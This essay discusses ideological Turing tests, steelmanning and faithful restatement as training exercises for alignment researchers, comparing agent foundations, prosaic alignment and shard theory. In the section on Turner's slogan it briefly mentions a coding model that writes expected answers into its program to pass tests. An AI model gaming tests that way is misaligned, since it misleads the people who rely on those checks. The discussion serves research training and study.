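# Ideological Turing tests and steelmanning across alignment frameworks as research training

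## What the exercises ask for and why alignment theorists use them

An ideological Turing test (ITT) tests whether someone can state a view they reject so well that people who hold it take them for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 for arguments between American liberals and libertarians. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also has rival schools, and a mentor can set a junior researcher a similar task, which is to revise a statement of another school's view until someone from that school accepts it. No alignment training programme appears to publish a formal test of this kind, and most documented cases are public exchanges between researchers, so in alignment this is more a possible training exercise than an established custom.

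Suppose a mentee has spent half a year in agent foundations, the part of alignment research that looks for a mathematical theory of agents and goals before relying on any particular system. Her mentor sends her to a colleague who trains language models on human feedback, and asks her to explain to him why his work makes sense. She says he works on current models because he can run experiments on them, and he hopes the results carry over. He replies that this is how his critics put it. He thinks the first dangerous systems will probably come from training methods like the present ones, that nobody will have time to invent others, and that he learns something about later failures whenever a method breaks on a current model. On her third attempt, he agrees that she has described his view. She still disagrees with him, but she now knows which claim she disagrees with, and she may notice that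 nobody in her own group has ever argued against it in front of her.

### Caplan's test

Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on 20 June 2011 in a post on Econlib, an economics site. He borrowed the name from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He was answering Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberal economists could give the conservative side of an argument while conservatives couldn't give the liberal one. Caplan doubted the claim but liked the idea behind it, and he suggested a way to measure the ability "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same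 among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking and voting.

A voter who guessed blindly would pick the impostor one time in six. Caplan set no pass mark, but he bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. He reasoned that anyone with a doctorate from a leading programme has studied Krugman's worldview in coursework, whereas Krugman would have to learn the libertarian one in his spare time. Alignment probably has a similar imbalance, since nearly everybody learns some machine learning but people study the theory of ideal agents only if they choose to. Caplan also wanted comparisons within a field, because an economist's failure to explain a political philosopher's views doesn't show much.

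His further inference deserves more caution. He counted it as evidence for a position if learning to explain it correctly leads almost automatically to agreement, and as evidence against it if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He admitted that this criterion is imperfect, especially for idiosyncratic views. Alignment schools are small and their members chose them, so the people best able to explain a school's view will often be those who found it attractive enough to study, which makes their agreement weak evidence.

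The post contains two tasks, stating a view and passing for a believer, and later definitions differ in which one they use. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory appears, define the ITT as pretending to hold an ideology convincingly enough that outside observers can't reliably pick out the pretender. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Ideological Turing test*, requires only the ability to state opposing views as well as their proponents do. The choice of judge also matters, and Caplan had people who held the view vote. One of his first commenters gave a good reason for this, which was that a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals far more easily than he would fool conservatives.

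A week later, in a follow-up on Econlib (2011), Caplan wrote that he feared questions about current events and personalities, political moods he could barely imagine, and current vocabulary. He also worried that, if simply asked for arguments, he would get carried away and forget that such questions also test whether he knows what people take for granted. A reader objected that the test was starting to measure acting rather than understanding. For training purposes the reader is mostly right, since a mentee gains little by learning a rival school's slang. But Caplan's last worry is about understanding as much as acting, because a mentee does benefit from knowing what that school takes for granted.

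Alignment researchers mostly use the term in its looser sense. A chat-room test needs five people who actually hold the view, which is hard to arrange when a school of thought has few members, and those members may well recognise each other's writing.

### Terms that sit close to it

*Steelmanning* means addressing the best form of an argument, even if its proponent gave a different one. Unlike an ITT answer, a steelman can succeed even if people who hold the view don't recognise it as their own, and people dispute whether this is a strength. The mentee in the example might have told her colleague that his experiments will one day supply data for a theory of agency, which may be a good reason to do his work even though it isn't why he does it.

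A *restatement* is an openly attributed summary of another person's view, which that person then accepts or corrects. The mentee gave three. A restatement differs from a strict ITT because the summarizer doesn't pretend to hold the view, so the person who holds it judges the content and can say what is wrong with it.

A *crux* is a claim that, if a person changed their mind about it, would also change their mind on the disputed question. For the colleague, one crux might be whether the first dangerous systems will come from methods like today's. Someone can pass an ITT without finding any crux, because they can describe a view accurately without identifying which of its claims the conclusion depends on. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses *delta* to mean a small difference between two people's models whose consequences account for most of their disagreement. Identifying a delta requires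 comparing two views, whereas an ITT requires describing only one.

### Older versions

Caplan quoted John Stuart Mill in support, but Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) demands more than the line people usually quote from it. Mill thought students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them with refutations attached. He estimated that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people had never done this, including those who could argue fluently for their own opinions. He also regretted the loss of Socratic dialogue and, to some extent, medieval disputation, which had forced students to feel the difficulty of a question, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute. However, Mill's student only has to listen, and the passage doesn't give opponents a chance to correct the student's understanding of their views.

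The psychologist Carl Rogers supplied that check. He presented it in a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, according to The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025). It reached managers through a 1952 *Harvard Business Review* article, which the magazine reprinted as *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991). Under his rule, before anyone in an argument speaks, they must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction. Rogers warned that people find this extremely hard, partly because someone who sees the matter from the other side risks changing their mind. He was also very hopeful, and supposed that if labour and management could each state the other's case in a way the other accepted, a reasonable solution would almost surely follow. John Gabarro of Harvard Business School replied, in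 a commentary printed with the 1991 reprint, that understanding can help a negotiation but cannot by itself resolve a conflict. That objection matters little for a training exercise, because the mentee and the holder of the view can still disagree completely at the end.

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory and peace research, turned the courtesy into a rule of debate. In *Three Modes of Conflict*, a lecture he gave in Hiroshima, Rapoport (1978) explained that a debater must state the opponent's case before presenting his own, and must keep trying until the opponent agrees that it has been presented well. Rapoport also required each side to state the conditions under which the other's view would be justified. He thought one could always find some. For example, someone who says that white is black is right about a photographic negative. The remaining disagreement is often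 about whether the conditions hold, which facts can frequently settle.

The second requirement may be the more useful one for alignment. An agent foundations researcher who says "your work is justified if the first dangerous systems resemble the ones you study" has replaced a disagreement about taste with a forecast about those systems. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper*, Wood (1961) accepted Rapoport's principles for conflicts between individuals wherever his assumptions apply, but found them difficult to follow even in favourable circumstances.

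The version most people now know comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Seven Tools for Thinking*, he says a critic should first re-express the target's position so well that the target wishes he had put it that way himself. The critic then lists points of agreement and mentions anything he has learned from the target before criticising. Dennett wrote these steps from memory of a lost correspondence, as he explained in a note reproduced in the RationalWiki article *Rapoport's Rules*, and they omit Rapoport's requirement about conditions. The first step is also more demanding than what Rogers asked for, because a target who wishes he had thought of the wording has received an improvement, which is some way towards a steelman. Dennett tried the approach on Robert Kane, whose view of free will he rejected, by sending him a draft chapter. Kane replied that the treatment was extensive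 and generally fair. Dennett admitted that other targets were less cordial.

### Three lineages

Each alignment school is a lineage of researchers who share problems, concepts and starting assumptions, and pass these on largely from mentor to mentee. Three of these schools matter most here.

Agent foundations researchers try to define agents, goals and good reasoning precisely enough to prove things about systems nobody has built. They assume that people who are still confused about these concepts will probably fail to align a very capable system, and they don't expect trial and error to clear up the confusion in time. A typical example is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so that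 reasoner can't be uncertain about a digit of pi that nobody has computed. Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical sentences as market prices and imagined traders betting against them. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that a computable procedure satisfies this criterion. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, but they weren't aiming for practical speed.

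Prosaic alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people want when developers build them with methods like today's machine learning. They assume that advanced AI will arrive this way, or at least that it might and that this is the case to prepare for. Paul Christiano, who named the approach, led a typical example of this work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained a model to predict those choices, then trained the agent to score well on it. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are awkward to specify by hand. Developers later trained chat assistants in much the same way.

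Shard theorists ask how training produces a system's values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hypothesized in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so training forms many context-dependent influences on decisions ("shards") rather than one goal that matches the reward. They assume that human values formed in a broadly similar way, so they treat people as evidence about AI. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network whose training mazes always had the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes reached it and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the network's path by editing those channels.

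### How a mentee inherits a framing

A framing is the set of concepts and assumptions that a lineage uses to pose its problems. Members often leave it unstated because they all share it already.

A theory mentee picks up a framework largely by working on problems her mentor suggests, which are already worded in its vocabulary. She brings back definitions and proofs, and learns from the mentor's reactions what counts as progress. Someone will probably catch a mistake in a proof, but neither she nor her mentor is well placed to notice if her definitions don't describe any system that people are going to build, because a theorem about ideal maximisers stays true whether or not trained networks ever resemble one.

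Mill imagined an opponent objecting that students of geometry understand their theorems without ever hearing anyone deny them. He agreed, because in mathematics there is nothing to say for the wrong side. But he thought that on every subject where opinions can differ, including natural science, a student had to learn why the rival account fails. The proofs in agent foundations are like those in geometry, but opinions can differ on the claim that a given formal problem captures something important about dangerous AI. A mentee can easily extend to that claim the confidence she has earned in the proofs. Mill wrote that the later members of a settled creed have "inherited, not adopted" their doctrine, and the phrase fits a researcher who can derive every result in her area but has never had to say why the area exists.

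Experiments can correct some inherited framings. Someone who fits a model to human choices soon finds out if it predicts them badly. But no experiment on present systems can settle whether later ones will resemble them, and the usual case for prosaic work depends on that resemblance. Similarly, a small maze network is weak evidence about how values form in much larger systems. So prosaic and shard theory mentees also inherit framings, though they see contrary results more often.

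An outside view could help because the mentee can't explain why the rival's work makes sense until she finds the premise it depends on. Often she has rejected that premise without arguing against it. In the opening example, she had assumed that nothing learned from today's models would hold for the systems that matter, and she recognized this as an assumption only when she had to deny it on someone else's behalf. Caplan's fear of arguing too much is also useful here. When a mentee argues at length for something that the holder of the view finds too obvious to mention, she has probably found an assumption built into his framing, and her own framing may well differ on that point. Shared words can hide such differences. One researcher may use "goal" for a function over outcomes, while another means whatever training happened to reinforce, and two people from the same lineage have little reason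 to ask each other what they mean by it. These are reasons to think the exercise could help, but whether passing it shows understanding is an empirical question.

There is a case for not questioning a framing. A junior researcher who reopens the premises every week won't prove much, and a research lineage gets work done partly because its members agree on what not to discuss. The outsider may also be wrong about the framing, and a beginner will find that hard to judge. The risk Rogers described, of being persuaded by the other view, is real for a researcher whose position depends on a single mentor. A mentor who would consider that change of mind a failure shouldn't set the exercise.

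## Choosing between faithful restatement and steelmanning

A mentor who sets an exercise has to decide whether the mentee should describe the rival view as its supporters understand it or build the best version of it she can. Contributors to LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued about this since at least 2016. They were discussing ordinary arguments rather than training, so some of their points apply to mentees better than others.

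### The case for restating

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) treats what a person believes as a factual question. A critic who credits someone with a more sensible belief than they hold is therefore wrong, however kindly the critic meant it. Bensinger argues that this mistake hides errors others could have learned from and makes the person's actions harder to understand, because people act on the beliefs they have. He would build most arguments around learning about the subject itself, trying to pass each other's ITTs (in the looser sense), and looking for cruxes, and would keep steelmanning for brainstorming.

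He criticizes "charity" more than steelmanning. The word covers both being friendly to someone and being accurate about them, so people can do the first and believe they have done the second. To avoid this confusion, he suggests practising on cases where the goals diverge. A mentee could try both of his examples, which are writing a steelman that openly says the original claim is false and working on passing someone's ITT by concentrating on their less plausible arguments.

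Bensinger quotes two people who agree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2016 that steelmanning is not a tool of understanding or communication. He thinks it suits someone who has met only a garbled version of an idea, such as Deepak Chopra's quantum mechanics, and wonders what a smart person might really think. Steelmanning someone in conversation, in his view, treats them as equally hapless. In 2017 he added that the "improved" argument is usually weaker than the real one. The same year Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that steelmen of his arguments rarely resembled his views. Instead of steelmanning others, he tried to find the premises behind their most important decisions.

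This testimony comes from two prominent people whom strangers often criticised, and strangers probably write worse steelmen than colleagues do. But a mentee from another lineage may also be something of a stranger, since she knows the vocabulary without sharing the assumptions. In the discussion under his post, Bensinger said that steelmanning gets in the way most when a view rests on background beliefs foreign to the reader, which describes alignment's schools fairly well.

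### The replies

Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, takes the opposite view to Bensinger. An ITT measures how well someone can model another person's model of the world, but Davis usually wants to know about the world itself. He couldn't pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception, and he accepts this because he doesn't have the time and already has strong reasons to doubt what both presuppose. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his own ITT first, since that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes.

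Davis says that improving an argument comes naturally to anyone who wants the truth. If someone's objection to his idea is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns about the weakness only if someone makes the repair. He compares this with programming, where a colleague suggests a change and the programmer accepts it with changes of her own. That practice is so common that it has no special name. He also points out that the community's advice has reversed. In 2008 Steven Kaas told readers that people who want to produce truth will fix their opponents' arguments, and by 2017 Yudkowsky was telling people to stop.

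Davis concedes that he would be alarmed if debating a believer did not make him better at passing that believer's ITT, though he wants that improvement to be a side effect. He also grants that some people who think they are steelmanning produce worse arguments than they started with, and he calls the ITT a crucial remedy for them. But he thinks anyone who often needs this remedy should find better people to talk to.

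The programming comparison is incomplete because programmers can run the code to see whether a change helped. Alignment researchers from different lineages often have no such test, so a reader who "fixes" another's argument can't easily tell whether she has improved it. Davis told a commenter that he expects ordinary reading comprehension to be enough in most cases. The commenter replied with an example in which someone holds a position for five reasons but leaves out one because it seems too obvious to mention and two because they are too subtle for a short post. The reader slightly misreads the remaining two, strengthens the misread versions, and never learns about the other three. So Davis and Bensinger disagree mostly about how often ordinary reading fails. Davis is probably right within one lineage, but a mentee reading work from another lineage may most need to hear the reason that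 seemed too obvious to mention.

Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, defends a freer practice. In his example, a friend notices that he is sad and recommends getting a dog. He doesn't like dogs much, and if he concentrates on passing the friend's ITT, he may dwell on how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. If he instead picks out the point he finds strongest, that a dog makes the house feel less empty, he realises that he should get a cat. Addison says the judge of a steelman is the person who makes it, and he compares steelmanning to writing fan fiction about somebody's idea. The example slightly overstates the case for steelmanning, because the friend did mention the empty house, and a full restatement would have included it. Addison benefited from choosing one point and dropping the friend's conclusion. He admits that he often stops at a steelman because an ITT is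 harder, and that he might learn more if he didn't.

The hardest reply for Bensinger to answer is a comment under his post. The commenter argues that all understanding involves translation, because nobody wants just to repeat another person's sounds. If someone keeps talking about "cake" and then mentions putting it in their purse, a good listener wonders what they mean by the word. The listener needs to keep a best current translation and remember where it fits worst. The commenter once argued about free will for over an hour with a religious man, who finally said that the commenter had to be right in some sense, since God knows the future. The man had objected only to the wording. If he had offered his own version of the point earlier, they could have used the hour to discuss something else. The commenter was also in a discussion at the time with someone whose ITT he could pass fairly well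 but whom he couldn't steelman, and he suspected that this was why he still didn't understand them.

Passing an ITT isn't enough, because a mentee can say everything a rival says, in an order the rival approves of, and still not see how a sensible person could find it convincing. The commenter offers his own version to the other person, who can refuse it, because he doesn't want to substitute his point for theirs and call that understanding. In that respect, his approach is close to Rogers's rule about restating.

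### One slogan, restated and strengthened

The shard theory slogan "reward is not the optimization target", which Alex Turner has defended since 2022, shows what faithful restatement and steelmanning each keep and lose. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its network so that it does more of whatever earned the reward. Researchers often describe this as training a system to maximize reward, and some have concluded that a very capable system would want reward above everything else. Turner denies that this conclusion follows.

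Suppose the mentee from agent foundations restates his claim to a shard theorist. The wording is illustrative and based on Turner's argument, and no shard theorist has judged it.

> Reward is what the training algorithm uses to change the network, not a goal the network receives. Say a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's computations are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, since pressing would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. A system could still come to value reward, but anyone who predicts this needs to explain how training would produce that result. Because reward is a tool for shaping values, designers should ask which rewards will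 produce good values instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

A careful person who holds this view would probably want the restatement to include two more points. First, Turner's claim is compatible with trained systems cheating. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass the tests has found an unintended way of doing the task, which he distinguishes from valuing the reward signal itself. Second, he has revised part of the argument, so a restatement that would have passed in 2022 could fail today. In 2022 he thought that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the algorithm to strengthen. In 2025 he acknowledged that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't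 produce it spontaneously.

Suppose she strengthens the claim instead. She doubts that anyone can say in English what a network is "thinking" when an update arrives, so she drops that part and keeps what she thinks is the real insight.

> Many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. If the exit is the only red thing in a maze, systems that seek exits, red things or reward all score equally well. So even a perfect reward function doesn't determine what a capable system will pursue, and we need a theory of which goals training produces before we can rely on it.

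This is a good argument. It doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or account of what the network computes. Turner's revision doesn't affect it, because reward-seeking was always one of the possibilities. Turner himself uses a similar argument when he answers the objection that training selects for high reward.

But it is no longer his view. Her version leaves out the mechanism, which matters to a shard theorist because it suggests how designers could influence the values that form. It also gives the system one goal, where shard theory expects many context-dependent influences. And she splits the problem, as her field often does, into choosing a good objective (outer alignment) and getting the system to adopt it (inner alignment). Turner rejects that split. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible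 AI at Berkeley, summarises his complaint. The usual plan is to capture what people want in a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), train on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

The two versions differ on whether designers should keep looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. The restatement implies that they should stop, while the steelman implies that they probably should continue and that they also face a second problem. A mentee who had written only the steelman could wrongly conclude that shard theorists agree with her, which is the sort of error Bensinger worries about.

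The restatement has drawbacks too. It keeps the claim about the robot's computations, which she doubts, but doesn't help her decide whether that claim is true. If she had stopped there, she might also have missed the argument most relevant to her own work. The commenter who wrote about translation would have her keep both versions and mark where they differ most. That would be the word "goal", which her version depends on and the shard theorist's doesn't.

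### Choosing by purpose

A reader of Davis's post suggested steelmanning when discussing positions and using ITTs when dealing with particular people. That is a reasonable starting point, but the right choice for a mentee depends on what she wants from the exercise.

A mentee who wants to find her own hidden assumptions should restate the view to someone who holds it. She would write and judge a steelman by her own standards, so an assumption she can't see would affect both steps. Yudkowsky allows one exception, which a mentor can use. A person may say "on my assumptions, the plausible thing that sounds most like this is" and then give the steelman, because this tells the other person what those assumptions are. Once the holder accepts her restatement, the mentee could show him her steelman, labelled as her own, and ask where he stops agreeing.

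Judging whether a claim is true requires the best arguments on both sides, and it hardly matters whose they are. *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends a game for one player, who writes a steelman of an argument, then of the counter-argument, then of the reply to that, and so on. A mentee can do this without taking up anyone else's time. A commenter under Addison's post asked why anyone would invent stronger versions of an argument when they could look up existing ones. In alignment, looking them up is usually the better place to start, because the lineages have published a great deal and their members have often already thought of the stronger version.

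A researcher who wants to salvage an idea can follow whatever seems interesting, as Addison does. Seeking approval from the person who holds the idea would only get in the way. But she should label the result honestly, which matters more the more she changes. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) lists ways of steelmanning that mirror the ways of building a straw man: amending an argument, deliberately shifting its focus, or fabricating a stronger one. If she amends a shard theorist's argument, she might still attribute it to him and note the change. If she fabricates a stronger one, she should say that shard theory gave her the idea and not attribute the conclusion to him.

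When she prepares to collaborate, she should again start with restatement and then look for cruxes, because she needs to predict what her colleague will do. Two people can agree to run the same experiment for different reasons and discover this only when the result is ambiguous and they want different follow-ups. A steelman can still save time, as it would have in the argument about free will. In Yudkowsky's version, she accepts her colleague's conclusion for a reason of her own and asks whether that is good enough to move on. He may say no because his exact argument matters for something later, and she should want to know that early.

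Brendan Mooney, who has taught undergraduates to read charitably, commented under Addison's post that he doubted anyone chooses between faithful restatement and steelmanning while talking. He compared making that choice to balancing on a skateboard by stopping now and then to ask which way to lean. He is probably right about live conversation, but a written exercise gives the mentee time to choose, and she can write the two versions on different days.

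Addison recommends aiming for the ITT during a conversation and steelmanning afterwards, and he notes that an ITT can make the later steelman stronger. Restating first also helps because a person who has written an improved version of an argument may soon remember it as the original.

### When to set it

A mentee who has no view yet can't take an ITT in the strict sense, because there is no position she rejects. She can still learn several schools' positions, which is worthwhile, ordinary coursework. But comparing them won't reveal her own hidden assumptions, because she hasn't acquired many, and she may adopt the position of whoever explained theirs best.

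Waiting too long also causes problems. After three years, a mentee has papers, friends and perhaps a job that depend on one framing, and she may have stopped noticing it. A sensible time is probably after she can explain what her own group works on and why, but before she commits to a long project. The mentee who had spent half a year in agent foundations was at about that point. This judgement is based on incentives and habits, and a mentor who knows the mentee may well have reason to choose another time.

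Before each exercise, a researcher should write a page on her own view and put it away. If the exercise exposes one of her assumptions, she can check the page to see whether she had stated it. Without the page, she'll be tempted to think she was aware of it all along.

### Cost and false balance

Davis's complaint about time applies to training as much as to debate. It is a good reason not to ask a mentee to pass an ITT for every school, but a weaker reason to skip the one that would most change her work if it were right. Three drafts and three conversations might take her three working days. If she is choosing a direction for the next two years, that is less than one per cent of the roughly 450 working days she is committing. The exercise doesn't have to improve her choice very often to be worth the time.

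Asking for the holder's time is harder to justify. If a dozen mentees each need three hours from the same shard theorist, he loses most of a week, and he gets less out of it than they do. A mentor can reduce this load by asking for the holder only once the mentee has checked her draft against his published work. Another commenter under Bensinger's post thought that aiming to pass an ITT for an unfamiliar way of thinking is almost always wasted effort, but that glimpsing a few more of its elements is often enlightening. For a school that bears only slightly on her work, a mentee could learn a few of those elements without trying to pass the test.

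Davis also worries that people will treat passing an ITT as a condition for criticising, which it should never become. A mentee who spots an error in a shard theory paper should report it right away, whether or not she could pass for a shard theorist.

Some people will object that the exercise encourages false balance, because mentees asked for the most convincing statement of every rival view may conclude that all the views are about equally good. This is a fair criticism of a lot of steelmanning. Yudkowsky wrote that it is a falsehood to pretend someone has a good argument when they don't, and Bensinger compared the habit to a game in which the players try to share out points fairly. Faithful restatement is less prone to this problem because it reports the bad arguments along with the good ones. A mentee who accurately says "they believe this mainly because of an analogy with human childhood,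 and they haven't tested it much" has done the exercise properly if people who hold the view agree.

Faithful restatement doesn't remove the danger altogether. Picking one rival school over another already suggests that it deserves a hearing, and a mentee who has spent three days with an articulate believer has heard one side at unusual length. So the mentor should ask her afterwards how likely she thinks the view is to be right, and accept a low probability if she can say which premise she doubts.

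## Running the exercise and scoring it

A mentor needs only a willing colleague to run the exercise, as in the opening example, but checking whether it worked requires arranging a few things in advance. The procedure below, which is not an established protocol, combines parts of a research method from sociology, the older rules about restating an opponent's case, and the public tests that bloggers have run on religion, diet and politics.

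### The steps in order

1. The mentor picks one claim and not a whole school, preferably a claim that would change the mentee's work if it were true. A whole school takes too long to learn. Thomas and Eli, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, reported about 75 hours of work on a survey of the field and still expected to have got some things wrong. A vague position is also too easy to imitate. In the comments on *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, which concerned a test between supporters and critics of the social justice movement, someone pointed out that anti-communists include social democrats, anarchists and monarchists, so a fairly sloppy monarchist might get past most of them.

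2. The mentor finds a holder of the view and asks whether he accepts the claim as worded. Two holders are better than one, because one may reject something that most of his colleagues believe. As in Caplan's test, critics of the view can't stand in for them.

3. The mentee reads what holders have written and leaves critics' summaries until later. She should note the dates, since people revise their arguments, and list any word that the texts seem to use in an unfamiliar sense.

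4. She writes the view in its own terms, in the first person and in no more than about 300 words, as the holder might put it to a colleague. A commenter under Caplan's original post on Econlib described how this often goes wrong. People take an opponent's argument, quietly swap his premises for their own, and then mock the result because it doesn't follow. To catch this, she can number her claims and write beside each one where a holder has said it. A claim without a reference may well be her own.

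5. She answers two or three questions that she hasn't seen before, which the holders write. A prepared statement proves little by itself. One reader of *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study that asked Americans to write as members of the other party, objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that a paragraph isn't very different. He wanted judges to be able to ask why.

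6. The holders mark each claim as right, partly right or wrong. They work separately and give a reason for every mark below "right". They also add anything important that she left out, because every sentence of a statement can be correct while the main reason is missing. If a holder merely dislikes her phrasing, he can say so without lowering the mark.

7. She revises, and the holders mark the new version. They need a fresh question each time, since she has now seen the old ones. Two or three rounds are probably enough. After that she may just be learning to copy the holder's sentences.

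8. She records what changed in her own view. She takes out the page about her own view that she wrote beforehand and compares it with what she now thinks, then writes a short reply to the statement that the holders accepted. Somebody suggested such replies to the entrants in the social justice test, and one of them wrote one. He objected that the character he had played treated all feminist criticism of video games as unfair accusation. A reply like his shows which premise the writer rejects. "Nothing changed" is an acceptable record, though she should add what would have to be true for her to change her mind.

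The questions in step 5 need the most thought. The best guidance comes from *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017). In the game, a member of a group puts written questions to two hidden people, another member and an outsider pretending to be one, and then decides which is which. The researchers encourage questioners to ask about things that only people immersed in the group's practices would understand, and to ask for examples, details or reasons. They discourage questioners from trying to work out who is lying, because the judgement should be about the substance of the answers.

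They sorted the questions people asked into five types: life history, preferences, opinions, knowledge and hypothetical situations. Hypothetical questions probably suit alignment best. A question about life history invites the mentee to make something up, and a question about knowledge may only test whether she has learned the jargon. But if someone who holds the view describes an experiment with an awkward result and asks her what he would do next, she has to use the view to work out an answer that nobody has published.

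It also helps if two holders write the questions together. In games about gender at the University of Granada, Collins and colleagues found that questions from groups of four, rather than individuals, roughly halved impostors' success with female judges. They think the discussion let people pool what they knew and discard ideas only one of them held. An alignment researcher writing alone may likewise test the mentee on an opinion without realising that his colleagues don't share it.

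### Three formats

The steps above describe an open restatement. A mentor could instead hide the mentee's answer among genuine ones and ask holders of the view to find it, or drop the essay and ask her to predict how a holder will answer a list of questions.

Open restatement teaches the most for the effort, because the holder explains each mistake. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a public guide to Paul Christiano's work, came out of a similar process, though it wasn't a training exercise. Its writer started out very confused, clarified matters with Christiano many times, and later added that Christiano had no major disagreements with the text but might have expressed many small points differently. This is encouraging, but readers can't tell which points he had in mind or whether several of them together would matter. They could if he had marked each claim. Another weakness of the format is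 that the holder knows he is marking a junior colleague and may be lenient.

In blind imitation, judges can't go easy on the mentee because they don't know which answer is hers. But she learns from a vote only that her answer seemed fake, so judges should also give their reasons, some of which will be more useful to her than others. Caplan voted in a religious test run by the blogger Leah Libresco and described his clues on Econlib (2011). He took mentions of obscure atheist authors, a clue about reading habits, as a sign of a real atheist. Long discussions of the problem of evil made him suspect a fake one, because he thought that argument troubles Christians but atheists seldom make much of it.

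The clue about evil would help a mentee because it is about which considerations matter to whom. An agent foundations researcher posing as a prosaic one could give herself away in a similar way, by spending half her answer on whether results from current models apply to later ones.

Prediction takes the least work for everyone involved. A holder privately answers ten yes-or-no questions, and the mentee gives a probability for each answer. Nobody has to disguise anything, and the questions can cover new cases directly. However, the mentee may predict a "yes" correctly without knowing the reason for it, so she should add a line of explanation to each forecast. One holder's answers also mix his school's view with his own quirks. If two holders answer a question differently, the mentor should drop it or keep it as a sign that the school has no settled position there.

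For a single mentee, an open restatement with a few predictions attached is probably the best use of a holder's afternoon. Blind imitation makes more sense for a programme with many mentees, which can reuse the questions and genuine answers. Collins and colleagues do this when they study groups whose members are hard to recruit. They collect questions and genuine answers once, gather about ten imitations for each set of questions, and show the resulting dialogues to new judges. Similarly, five holders could write genuine answers that would serve a year's mentees, as long as nobody passed on the questions.

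### Blind imitation in a small field

In a small school of thought, judges may recognise each other's writing. A judge who can pick out the five genuine answers this way will find the mentee's by elimination, without considering how well it explains the view.

Removing names doesn't solve this. In some of their smaller games, Collins and colleagues sent every message through a "postman" who made it anonymous and kept track of who was who, but a postman doesn't change the prose. Writers can try to disguise their own style, but that can make sincere answers harder to write. One entrant in Libresco's test, describing her sincere answer, wrote on Patheos that she had found it really tough to answer questions about subjects so important to her without her ordinary examples and language. If holders have to give up their usual examples, their sincere answers get worse and the mentee has an easier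 standard to meet.

A mentor could ask someone outside the school to rewrite all six answers in the same plain style, then have each author check that the meaning is unchanged. Alternatively, the mentor could take the genuine answers from the school's junior members, whose writing fewer people know. Their answers may also make a fairer comparison, since mentees aren't expected to write like the field's founder.

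Including genuine answers is worthwhile despite these difficulties, because it shows how often holders accept a genuine answer. Asking holders only whether the mentee's answer could have come from one of them would not show this. In the social justice test, 75 per cent of readers believed one writer's imitation of the other side, yet his sincere entry tied for the most suspected of the sincere ones from his own side, which he blamed on haste and brevity. A 60 per cent acceptance rate is a bad result for a mentee if holders accept genuine answers 90 per cent of the time, but as good as anyone could get if they accept genuine answers 60 per cent of the time too.

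Judges also tend to believe what they read. The readers of the Democratic and Republican statements said "real" too often overall. In *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!*, coin flips decided which diet each entrant wrote about and whether the answer was sincere. One judge reported that every entry had seemed at least 50 per cent likely to be genuine. Another had the same trouble and reasoned that he must be too generous if random answers usually looked credible to him, so he moved almost all his estimates to between 40 and 60 per cent.

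Libresco collected genuine entries efficiently by having each participant write both a sincere entry and an imitation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, described the method when she began. She recruited fifteen people, some atheist and some Christian, and had each of them answer four questions as an atheist and then four as a Christian. Two alignment groups could do the same with their mentees, who would also learn how convincing their sincere answers are.

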